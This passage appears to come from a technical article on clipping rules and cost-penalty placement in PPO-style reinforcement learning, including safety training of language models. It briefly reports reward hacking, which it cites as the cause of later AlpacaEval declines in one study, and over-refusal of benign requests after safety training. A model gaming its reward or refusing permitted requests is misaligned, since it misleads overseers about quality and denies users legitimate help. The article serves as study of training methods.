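$$\min(\rho_t,\, c)\; A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

When a token's ratio has reached 100, the update still changes the token's probability, but with weight $c$ instead of 100. Lambert describes this as accepting some bias to reduce variance. It also removes the trust region, because nothing stops the probability from moving further.

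The evidence on CISPO is mixed. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it matched DAPO's AIME score in half the training steps, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax kept it for later models. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance of recent methods. But it collapsed in several experiments by Qi and colleagues. Numerical mismatch may explain part of the difference, since Qi and colleagues ran their stability tests in a low-precision format chosen to expose such problems.

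### Limits that account for probability

BandPO keeps the clip but gives each token its own interval. For a chosen divergence limit $\delta$, it finds the highest and lowest probabilities the token could have in any distribution within that limit. With total variation distance, the interval for the ratio is $1 \pm \delta/p$, where $p$ is the token's starting probability. The token's probability can therefore change by up to $\delta$ whatever the value of $p$, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. With KL divergence, a short numerical search finds the ends of the interval.

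Qi and colleagues' method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), removes a token's gradient when the divergence between the old and new distributions exceeds $\delta$ and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. Storing whole distributions takes too much memory, so the usual version treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation divergence is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}|$.

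In this two-outcome form, DPPO and BandPO are the same rule. Among distributions that give the sampled token a particular probability, the one nearest the old distribution scales all other tokens' probabilities by the same factor, and its divergence from the old distribution equals the two-outcome divergence. Both papers use 0.05 as their main KL limit. DPPO adds a requirement to use recorded old probabilities and a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately.

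The quadratic penalty of Çağatan and colleagues, called clipping-free policy optimisation (CFPO), is still a function of the sampled ratio, so it treats rare and common tokens as unequally as the clip does. The following limits come from applying each formula to a token at 0.01 with a positive advantage and one at 0.99 with a negative advantage:

| Rule | 0.01 can rise to | 0.99 can fall to |
|---|---|---|
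| Clip, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.012 | 0.79 |
| Clip-Higher, 0.8–1.28 | 0.0128 | 0.79 |
| CISPO | No limit | No limit |
| BandPO or two-outcome DPPO, KL limit 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.92 |
| Two-outcome DPPO, total variation limit 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Two-outcome DPPO, total variation limit 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| CFPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.012 | 0.79 |

These are the points at which a token's own gradient stops or reverses. As with the ordinary clip, other samples can carry it further.

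Qi and colleagues used a total variation limit of 0.2 in most of their large experiments, which still allows their example of a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80. The two-outcome form also doesn't measure changes among the tokens the old policy didn't sample. It measures no change in the earlier three-action example, where the sampled action stayed at 0.50 while the other two shifted. The 20-token version would detect that shift, but it performed no better in training.

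Li and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and BandPO's average score was 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than Clip-Higher's. On the 3-billion model, upper-bound clipping of tokens with probability below 0.2 made up about a fifth of all clipping under the fixed intervals and almost none under BandPO. BandPO clipped about as much in total as the standard clip. When Li and colleagues loosened BandPO's limit for high-probability tokens to match Clip-Higher's, average scores fell on all four models, so the tighter limit on these tokens seems to matter as well.

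### DPPO in training

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable method should eventually score 100%. DPPO came close. An unclipped method collapsed, and so did a clipped one that used recomputed old probabilities. DPPO also collapsed when it used recomputed probabilities.

To find the updates responsible, they then started from the unclipped method and blocked only those that lowered a sampled token's probability by 0.5 or more in a response with a negative advantage. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, yet blocking them stabilised training. This is good evidence for having a limit, but it doesn't count against the standard clip, because a fall of 0.5 or more always gives a ratio of 0.5 or less, which the clip would also block if it used the recorded probabilities.

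The evidence that clipping slows the learning of rare tokens is more direct. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing both clip bounds for tokens with probability below 0.1 made learning substantially faster and worked better than removing either bound alone. Removing only the upper bound, an extreme form of Clip-Higher, brought little gain. Removing only the lower bound made learning fast at first, but then the responses lost their variety and the reward dropped.

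Five larger runs used about 13,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO finished ahead of Clip-Higher in all five. Clip-Higher collapsed in one of them and CISPO in another.

Qi and colleagues also compared DPPO with clipped GRPO on general conversation, using a learned reward model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses with a fixed competitor's. After 150 steps, DPPO's length-adjusted win rate was 80.9%, against 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. DPPO's reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but its later AlpacaEval scores were lower. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, which the better limit on each update did not prevent. Another run used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, but they reported only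 the reward model's score for it and no separate test of harmful answers or refusals.

### The quadratic penalty in training

Çağatan and colleagues' mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 7,500 training problems. Despite its extra stability, CFPO broke down on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter base models when training made 16 passes over each batch. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, those two sizes also did worse with CFPO than with clipped GRPO, more often leaving answers unfinished or switching language.

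Their alignment experiment comes closer to safety. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a learned reward model, changing only the clipped objective and keeping the other settings. In this table, which covers the runs with a reference-model penalty, higher is better throughout:

| Measure | Before | Clipped | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
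| AlpacaEval win rate, unadjusted | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 0.401 | 0.392 | 0.441 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

The clipped model's responses grew longer as its reward rose, which explains why its advantage disappears after adjusting for length. When runs without the reference-model penalty are counted, clipped training lowered the general benchmark average by 12–16%, and CFPO lowered it by 4–5%. CFPO's smaller losses are consistent with its smaller updates, but its reward also rose more slowly, so part of the difference may come from less optimisation overall. Of these tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring safety. Çağatan and colleagues did not measure harmful compliance or over-refusal.

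### Refusals and rare safe replies

The consequences for safety training are therefore an inference from the arithmetic and from results on other tasks. A model trained to refuse often opens with the same few words, so the first token of a refusal can have a probability close to 1. Suppose that probability is 0.99 and developers penalise refusals of legitimate requests. Under the clip, a single batch can lower it to 0.79, which raises the share of other openings from 1% to 21%. If the change spreads to similar but harmful requests, the model could lose much of its protection against them even though every sampled ratio stays inside the clipping interval. Spillover in the other direction is a known problem. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that suppressing harmful behaviour can cause unnecessary refusals of benign requests.

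New safe behaviour may have the opposite problem of being learned too slowly. According to *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), once a model has begun to comply with a harmful request, its probabilities typically shift heavily towards continuing. A refusal at that point is rare, and the clip limits how quickly a rare continuation can become more likely. If the refusal's first token has a probability of 0.001 and every update reaches the limit, raising it above 0.5 takes 35 batches with the standard clip, 26 with Clip-Higher and 3 with a total variation limit of 0.2. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes safety training that already uses Clip-Higher's interval of 0.8 to 1.28, with no reference-model penalty.

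A looser clipping limit helps only if the model sometimes produces a safe response. On difficult harmful prompts, all the responses in a GRPO group may be equally unsafe, in which case their advantages are zero under any clipping rule.

Letting rare tokens gain probability faster can also speed up the harmful ones among them. Under the standard clip, the harmful answer took 13 batches to go from a probability of 5% to above 50%. With a total variation limit of 0.2, it would need only three if the reward still favoured it.

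## Where the harm term enters the clipped objective

A clipping rule only limits how fast a harmful answer can gain probability. To make the answer less likely, developers have to include its cost in the objective, weighted by the multiplier $\lambda$. They can subtract the cost from the reward, subtract the cost advantage from the reward advantage, or give the cost its own clipped term. These choices are nearly interchangeable on the first gradient step of each batch. Once ratios leave the clipping interval, the same harmful answer can produce a gradient that lowers its probability, a gradient that raises it, or no gradient, depending on the choice.

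### Three placements

The simplest placement changes only the reward:

$$\hat r_t = r_t - \lambda c_t$$

PPO then computes advantages from $\hat r_t$ and runs as usual. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, used this penalised reward with PPO, adjusting $\lambda$ during training, to keep average motor torque below 25% on six simulated robots. The final torque was below the limit on three robots and between 25.2% and 26.7% on the other three.

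Developers can instead compute a reward advantage $A^R_t$ and a cost advantage $A^C_t$, and then combine them:

$$A_t = \frac{A^R_t - \lambda A^C_t}{1+\lambda}$$

OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, combines the reward and cost advantages in its version of PPO-Lagrangian. It then applies the single clip from its ordinary PPO code to the combined advantage.

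The remaining option is to clip reward and cost separately and combine the results:

$$L_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A^R_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A^R_t\big)\right]$$

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(\rho_t A^C_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A^C_t\big)\right]$$

$$L = \frac{L_R - \lambda L_C}{1+\lambda}$$

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives the cost its own clipped surrogate, and *PPO-EAL* (2026) uses the same pair of minimum and maximum for robot control. In language-model training, *ORPG* (2026) keeps a separate clipped objective, and therefore a separate gradient, for each of several rewards.

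The threshold $d$ does not appear in these formulas. Subtracting a constant from the expected cost does not change the policy gradient, so in a Lagrangian method the threshold affects the policy only through $\lambda$.

Tessler and colleagues showed that, for a fixed policy and multiplier, the penalised reward has value $V_R - \lambda V_C$. Its advantage is therefore $A^R - \lambda A^C$. With exact value functions, penalising the reward and combining the advantages give the same update, apart from the factor $1+\lambda$.

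Clipping each advantage separately gives a different objective from combining the advantages and then clipping. *PROMO* (2026), a method for training four-legged robots on several objectives, combines the advantages first. The paper notes that the order matters because the clip depends on the sign of the advantage it is applied to.

### Why the cost term takes a maximum

The clipped reward term never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, so clipping can only make an update look less rewarding than the surrogate predicts. The clipped cost should never be lower than its surrogate, because underestimating cost could make a harmful update look acceptable.

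The maximum follows from treating a reduction in cost as a reward. An action with cost advantage $A^C$ then has a reward-like advantage of $-A^C$, and the ordinary clipped term for it is

$$\min\big(-\rho A^C,\ -\text{clip}(\rho)\,A^C\big) = -\max\big(\rho A^C,\ \text{clip}(\rho)\,A^C\big)$$

where $\text{clip}(\rho)$ is short for the clipped ratio. Multiplying by −1 reverses the order of the two numbers, so the smaller one becomes the larger. The objective subtracts $\lambda$ times this maximum.

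*Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the clip to sampled plans of action, writes the reward term as one formula for positive advantages and another for negative ones. The cost term has a matching form:

$$\ell_C(\rho, A^C) = \begin{cases} A^C \max(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } A^C \ge 0 \\ A^C \min(\rho,\, 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } A^C < 0 \end{cases}$$

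When $\epsilon = 0.2$, lowering the probability of an action more harmful than average improves the objective only until the probability has fallen by 20%, but any increase incurs the full penalty. Raising the probability of an action safer than average improves the objective only until the probability has risen by 20%, and any decrease incurs the full penalty.

The overestimate matters most in methods that compare the predicted cost with the threshold. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, predict the cost after an update as

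$$J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{L_C}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the current cost is 24, the limit is 25 and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the unclipped cost surrogate averages 0.008, the predicted cost is 24.8 and the update appears safe. If the clipped version averages 0.02, the predicted cost is 26 and the penalty for exceeding the limit applies. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) also compare a clipped cost surrogate with the remaining budget. Combined advantages don't provide this prediction because they already mix reward and cost.

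The maximum overestimates only the surrogate cost. The true cost can still exceed the maximum, because the new policy visits different states and the maximum doesn't account for that. Errors in the estimated cost advantages can also make the maximum too low.

### One harmful answer under each form

Suppose a language model gives an answer that is useful but partly dangerous. Its reward advantage is 1, its cost advantage is 0.8, and $\epsilon = 0.2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined advantage is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the answer is slightly favourable. The calculation below leaves out the division by $1+\lambda$, which would halve every number.

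The slope is the change in the objective per unit of ratio. Training raises the answer's probability when the slope is positive and lowers it when the slope is negative. While the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, every form has a slope of 0.2.

Now suppose that other samples in the batch have carried the ratio to 1.3. With combined advantages, the objective is

$$\min(1.3 \times 0.2,\ 1.2 \times 0.2) = 0.24$$

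The smaller value is the clipped one, so the slope is 0 and this sample leaves the answer's probability where the other samples have put it. With separate clips, the reward term is $\min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2$, also with slope 0. The cost term is $\max(1.04, 0.96) = 1.04$, which still depends on the ratio. The objective is therefore $1.2 - 1.04 = 0.16$ with slope −0.8, so this sample pushes the harmful answer's probability down substantially.

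If the cost term wrongly takes a minimum, it becomes 0.96. That number no longer depends on the ratio, and the push disappears.

At a ratio of 0.7, combined advantages give $\min(0.14, 0.16) = 0.14$ with slope 0.2. With separate clips, the reward term is 0.7 with slope 1, while the cost term is $\max(0.56, 0.64) = 0.64$ with slope 0. Lowering the answer's probability further would still reduce the reward term but would no longer reduce the cost term. Separate clips therefore push the probability up five times as strongly as combined advantages do.

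Raising $\lambda$ to 2 makes the same answer unfavourable on balance, since $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$. The table gives the slopes for both multipliers, assuming exact value functions and no division by $1+\lambda$.

| Form | $\lambda=1$, ratio 0.7 | $\lambda=1$, ratio 1.3 | $\lambda=2$, ratio 0.7 | $\lambda=2$, ratio 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised reward or combined advantages | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
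| Separate clips, maximum for cost | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Separate clips, minimum for cost (wrong) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Clipped reward, unclipped cost | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

With the correct separate clips, the slope is positive below the interval and negative above it for both multipliers, so each sample moves its own ratio back towards the interval. An ordinary clip often has zero slope outside the interval. Separate clips therefore limit the update more tightly, but they are not always safer. At $\lambda = 2$ and a ratio of 0.7, they push the answer's probability back up even though its harm outweighs its usefulness.

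The same happens in reverse for a safe refusal that scores badly on helpfulness. Suppose its reward advantage is −1, its cost advantage is −0.8, and $\lambda = 1$. If its ratio has fallen to 0.7, clipping the terms separately pushes the ratio up with slope 0.8, while clipping the combined advantage gives a slope of zero. If the ratio has risen to 1.3, separate clipping pushes it down with slope −1, compared with −0.2 for the combined advantage.

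For any sample, the objective with separate clips is at most the objective with combined advantages, because the sum of two minimums can't exceed the minimum of the sums. Before dividing by $1+\lambda$, the gap is

$$|\rho - \text{clip}(\rho)| \times \min\big(|A^R|,\ \lambda |A^C|\big)$$

when the two advantages have the same sign, and zero when they have opposite signs. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the gap is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ at both ratios. The placement therefore makes no difference for answers that are both helpful and safe, or both unhelpful and harmful, compared with the policy's average. It matters for answers that trade one against the other, and only once their ratios leave the interval. That never happens with one update per batch, but it can happen often with many.

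### The wrong operator and the missing clip

Taking the minimum in the cost term reverses the purpose of the clip. The cost provides no gradient to correct a harmful answer that has become more likely, yet if the answer has already become much less likely, the cost keeps pushing its probability down without limit. For a safe answer, the cost provides no gradient to raise the probability once it has fallen by more than 20%, but otherwise it can push the probability up without limit.

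*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this version in its formulas, which take a minimum for both surrogates and then subtract the cost surrogate. The agents had to avoid hazards described in written instructions, and they still learned safer behaviour than agents trained with plain PPO. This result does not show that the minimum is harmless, because the method kept the default settings of an existing PPO-Lagrangian implementation, whose code may not share the error in the printed formula.

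Other versions clip only the reward term. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) writes PPO-Lagrangian as the clipped reward objective with a cost term outside the clip. FSRL, another code library for safe reinforcement learning, also leaves the cost surrogate unclipped. So does OmniSafe's code for P3O, although the formula Zhang and colleagues published for that method clips the cost.

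An unclipped cost still corrects a harmful answer whose probability has risen, as the last row of the table shows. However, the cost term does not stop the probability from falling far below its value under the old policy. By default, FSRL guards against this by ending the updates on a batch when the estimated KL divergence exceeds 0.03. A developer who leaves the cost unclipped needs a similar limit, particularly when $\lambda$ is large.

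Two experiments that report results for PPO-Lagrangian may have trained with different objectives. OmniSafe's version applies one clip to the combined reward and cost advantages, while FSRL's clips the reward term and leaves the cost term unclipped.

### One value function or two

A penalised reward needs only one value function, which predicts the future total of $r - \lambda c$. The other placements use separate value functions for reward and cost, a setup that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes as common. For a large language model, the second value function considerably increases the memory needed for training.

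The single value function becomes inaccurate when $\lambda$ changes. Suppose the policy's expected total reward from some state is 10 and its expected total cost is 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the correct prediction is 6. If $\lambda$ rises to 2, the correct prediction drops to 2, but the network still predicts 6 until it has learned from new data. Advantages computed from complete returns are then 4 too low, so an action with a true advantage of +3 appears to have an advantage of −1.

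Subtracting the same amount from every action's advantage in a state makes the gradient estimate noisier but doesn't change its average on the first step. It can change the average on later steps, because clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. The action in the example would lose its gradient below a ratio of 0.8 instead of above 1.2, so the update could lower the probability of a good action and then provide no gradient to raise it again.

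Stooke and colleagues used two value functions for this reason, since their multiplier could change rapidly. For a given policy, neither the expected reward nor the expected cost depends on $\lambda$. If the expected reward is 10 and the expected cost is 4, then when $\lambda$ goes from 1 to 2, the code can compute the new combined value, $10 - 2 \times 4 = 2$, without retraining either value function. Tessler and colleagues instead assumed that the value function learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all. Their convergence proof depends on this ordering, which a fast-moving multiplier would violate.

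Using two value functions separates learning the cost from learning the reward, but according to the survey, cost values can be hard to estimate in complex environments. If serious harm occurs in one response out of 1,000, most batches contain little evidence about which states lead to it. A penalised reward has the same problem, because its single value function has to predict these rare costs together with the reward.

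GRPO has no value function, so this difference between the placements disappears. But GRPO rescales scores within each group of responses, so it still matters whether reward and cost are combined before or after that step. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) standardises them separately and then combines them.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

Stooke and colleagues found that a large multiplier can make the change in the policy's parameters excessive and destabilise learning. They therefore divided the whole objective by $1+\lambda$, which gives reward and cost these weights:

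$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The weights always add up to 1. They are 0.5 and 0.5 when $\lambda = 1$, and 0.1 and 0.9 when $\lambda = 9$. If the reward and cost gradients each have length at most $g$, the division reduces the maximum possible length of the combined gradient from $(1+\lambda)g$ to $g$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the division doesn't change which policy scores highest.

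Ratio clipping can't replace this division. Clipping has no effect on the first step of each batch, so with plain gradient ascent and $\lambda = 99$, the undivided objective could make that step up to 100 times as long. On later steps, clipping depends on the ratio and the sign of the advantage, and the division doesn't change either of them.

Other parts of the software can make dividing by $1+\lambda$ partly or wholly redundant. The Adam optimiser adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor, so the division then helps mainly when $\lambda$ changes quickly. PROMO rescales its combined advantages over the whole batch before clipping. This removes any common factor, so dividing by $1+\lambda$ first would have no effect.

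The division also doesn't correct for differences in scale between reward and cost. If the cost gradient is ten times as long as the reward gradient, $\lambda = 1$ gives the cost ten times as much influence on the update. Stooke and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two lengths. They tested the correction on a simulated navigation task with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three learning curves differed greatly without the correction but were nearly identical with it.

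FSRL instead standardises the reward and cost advantages separately in each batch, which also means that the multiplier $\lambda$ no longer measures how many units of reward the policy gives up to avoid one unit of cost. If reward advantages have a standard deviation of 10 and cost advantages one of 0.1, standardising both multiplies the cost's weight relative to the reward by 100.

### Comparisons between the placements

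There appears to be no published experiment that trains with a safety cost and varies only where that cost enters the objective. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest. It describes three multi-objective variants of PPO: combining the advantages before a single clip, standardising the advantages before combining them, and clipping each objective separately before applying the weights. However, its objectives are rewards with chosen weights, not a cost with a threshold and a multiplier that changes during training.

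Safety benchmarks compare methods that place the harm term differently, but the methods differ in other ways too. *HASARD* (2025) tests agents that act on visual input. PPO with cost as a negative reward balanced reward against cost, with no guarantee of meeting the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limits but often earned the lowest reward. P3O earned noticeably more reward but exceeded the limit in several environments. These methods also set the weight on cost differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of placement. *CRAX* (2026), which benchmarks many of the same methods, has the same problem.

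How a method sets the weight can matter a great deal. CRAX describes PPOPID as a refinement of PPO-Lagrangian with a more responsive rule for the multiplier. In HASARD, PPOPID consistently met the limits and most often outperformed the other methods, while ordinary PPO-Lagrangian fluctuated as its multiplier changed.

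## How the weight of the penalty is set

Developers have to decide how heavily the harm term counts, wherever they put it. They can fix the weight before training or adjust it during training based on the harm they measure.

### A fixed weight

A constant weight keeps the objective the same throughout training, but developers have to find the right weight by trial and error. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well this search can work. They trained PPO on eight simulated robot tasks with 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, running each weight ten times on each task, and selected the best weight for each cost limit. On the four navigation tasks, each tested with limits of 10 and 25, the final cost still exceeded the limit in four of the eight cases. In another case it was 4.8, far below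 the limit of 25.

A weight that suits one task may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest weight that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 on one task, 10 on two tasks and 30 on two more.

### A Lagrange multiplier

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight after each batch. If $\hat J_C$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta_\lambda$ is the multiplier's learning rate, the update is

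$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta_\lambda(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.10, the observed cost is 0.18 and the learning rate is 0.5. The multiplier rises by $0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.04$, for example from 1.00 to 1.04. If the next batch has a cost of 0.07, the multiplier falls by 0.015, to 1.025.

Such small steps delay the correction, and the policy exceeds the threshold in the meantime. If the multiplier starts at 0 and must reach 3 before the policy meets the threshold, a steady excess of 0.08 takes 75 batches to raise it that far.

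The delay leads to overshoot. Because the multiplier adds up past excesses, it keeps rising while the cost is above the threshold and peaks just as the cost returns to it. The strong penalty then pushes the cost well below the threshold, and the policy earns less reward than the threshold allows until the multiplier has fallen. By then the multiplier may be too small, and the cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or overshoot on most tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

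Solving for the best multiplier after every batch would not help, because the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$ when the policy is held fixed. The exact solution is therefore 0 whenever the cost is below the threshold and the largest permitted value whenever it is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a bang-bang response and changes the objective so that the best multiplier can lie between these two values.

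A higher learning rate shortens the delay, but Stooke and colleagues found that it also reduced reward. At a rate of 0.1 on one task, the cost stayed under control, but the multiplier swung between extremes and disrupted learning. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to constraint violations.

### Proportional and derivative corrections

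Control engineers call a correction based on accumulated error integral control. Many industrial controllers add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues applied this combination, known as PID control, to the multiplier:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the threshold, $I$ is the accumulated excess and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the previous batch. Neither $I$ nor $\partial$ can fall below zero, so the derivative term resists increases in cost without slowing decreases.

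Suppose $K_I$ is 0.5, the proportional and derivative coefficients are both 2, and the cost has just risen from 0.15 to 0.18. If the accumulated excess is 2.08, the integral term contributes 1.04, the proportional term 0.16 and the derivative term 0.06, for a total of 1.26. If the cost then drops to 0.07, the total falls to 0.965, while the ordinary multiplier would fall only from 1.04 to 1.025.

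Stooke and colleagues explain the steadier behaviour with an equation from mechanics. If training minimises an objective $f(\theta)$ in continuous time while keeping a constraint $g(\theta)$ at zero, adding a proportional term with strength $\beta$ makes the parameters obey

$$\ddot\theta + \big(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^\top\big)\,\dot\theta + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0$$

This describes a spring with friction. The multiplier's learning rate $\alpha$ sets the stiffness, and the matrix $A$, which depends on the curvature of $f$ and $g$, supplies the friction. The term with $\beta$ can only add friction, along the direction in which the constraint value changes.

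In the experiments, proportional control reduced total constraint violation during training on all four tasks when the integral coefficient was below 0.1. On a task with a four-legged robot, it achieved combinations of high reward and low violation that the ordinary multiplier did not reach at any learning rate. Derivative control removed the initial overshoot on another task.

Later results for PID control are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier with TRPO, even after considerable tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate on one task was 51% with a derivative coefficient of 1 and 99.8% with 0.001. On a second task it was above 99% at every setting. *LOCU* (2026) reports that PID control with several constraints was stable only in a narrow range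 of coefficients.

Noise may explain some of this sensitivity. If 10% of responses are harmful, the harm rate in a batch of 512 has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and the difference between two batches has a standard error of 1.9 points. The derivative term counts only increases in the harm rate, so noise alone raises the multiplier on average. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms for this reason.

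Spoor and colleagues compared both rules on the four navigation tasks. The ordinary multiplier met a limit of 10 on all four tasks, and the PID version met it on one. With a limit of 25, the ordinary multiplier narrowly missed on three tasks and the PID version missed on one. However, Spoor and colleagues set the derivative coefficient to zero and the proportional coefficient to 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues used proportional coefficients of 0.25 and 1. The proportional term therefore added only 0.001 for an excess cost of 10, so these runs are a weak test of PID control.

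### Exact penalties

An exact penalty has a fixed weight but applies only to harm above the threshold. If the developers of the assistant with permissive, moderate and strict policies allow 10 harmful answers per 1,000 requests, then with penalty weight $\kappa$ the moderate policy scores 920, the strict one 850 and the permissive one $940 - 30\kappa$. The moderate policy therefore scores highest for any $\kappa$ above 2/3, even 100. With an ordinary fixed weight of 10, the strict policy scored highest because the penalty applied to every harmful answer.

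The weight still has to be large enough to enforce the limit. If the limit is 5, the best permitted choice is a random mixture of the moderate and strict policies, which answers 876.25 benign requests on average. With $\kappa = 5$, the moderate policy scores $920 - 25 = 895$, which is higher than the mixture's score, even though it causes twice the permitted harm. With $\kappa = 10$, it scores 870, which is lower. The two scores are equal at $\kappa = 8.75$, the optimal Lagrange multiplier for this limit.

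Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O), the method of Zhang and colleagues, builds such a penalty into PPO. It maximises

$$L_R - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\ L_C + (1-\gamma)(J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) - d)\big)$$

where $L_R$ and $L_C$ are the clipped surrogates for reward and cost, with a maximum in the latter. While the predicted cost is within the threshold, the second term is zero and the update is ordinary PPO. Once the predicted cost exceeds it, the penalty applies at full strength immediately, without the multiplier's delay.

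Zhang and colleagues proved that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least the largest optimal multiplier among the constraints. If $\kappa$ exactly equals that multiplier, policies can tie. For example, the moderate policy and the mixture both score 876.25 when $\kappa = 8.75$. Milosevic and colleagues' version of the theorem rules out such ties by requiring a strictly larger $\kappa$. It also assumes that the problem is convex, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

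### Why the penalty and the clip need each other

The proof of exactness assumes data from the states that the new policy visits, but the batch holds the old policy's states. Zhang and colleagues showed that the worst-case error from this substitution is of order

$$\kappa\, m \sqrt{\delta}$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints and $\delta$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies. Each predicted cost can be wrong by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, the penalty multiplies that error by $\kappa$, and the errors from $m$ constraints add up. Making $\kappa$ ten times as large multiplies this bound by ten, and $\delta$ would have to be a hundred times smaller to compensate.

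P3O needs the clip because, without some limit on the update, a penalty that is exact in theory could act on a badly wrong prediction of cost. It also needs the penalty, because the clip does not account for harm. The penalty has to work at a finite weight, since no fixed amount of clipping could contain the error if the weight grew without limit. Squared penalties do not meet this requirement, because they reproduce the constrained solution exactly only as their weight grows without limit. Logarithmic barriers have the same problem with their sharpness.

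One version of P3O raises the penalty weight $\kappa$ by a constant factor at each step, up to a maximum. Because clipping doesn't reliably bound the KL divergence, this version also ends the updates on a batch when the divergence leaves a chosen range. The other version standardises the advantages and keeps $\kappa$ fixed. CS-RLHF, a method for language models, also keeps its penalty weight fixed.

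### Acting earlier or in proportion to the slope

P3O gives no warning as the policy approaches the threshold. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the threshold early in training can get stuck at a solution that is safe but earns little reward. Their method, C3PO, makes only part of the remaining budget available to each update. If $b = d - J_C(\pi_{\text{old}})$ is the remaining budget and $\Delta C$ is the predicted increase in cost, the penalty is

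$$\kappa\,\max\big(0,\ \Delta C - \min(b,\, wb)\big)$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the cost is 15, the limit is 25 and $w = 0.05$. The next update can raise the cost by 0.5 without a penalty, and the one after that by 0.475. Using 90% of the budget takes at least 45 such updates. If the cost is already above the limit, $b$ is negative and the formula is the same as P3O's. It is also the same when $w = 1$.

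CSPO, from Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the Lagrange multiplier and adds a temporary correction while the policy is over the threshold. If $g$ is the excess cost, the effective multiplier at the start of an update is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

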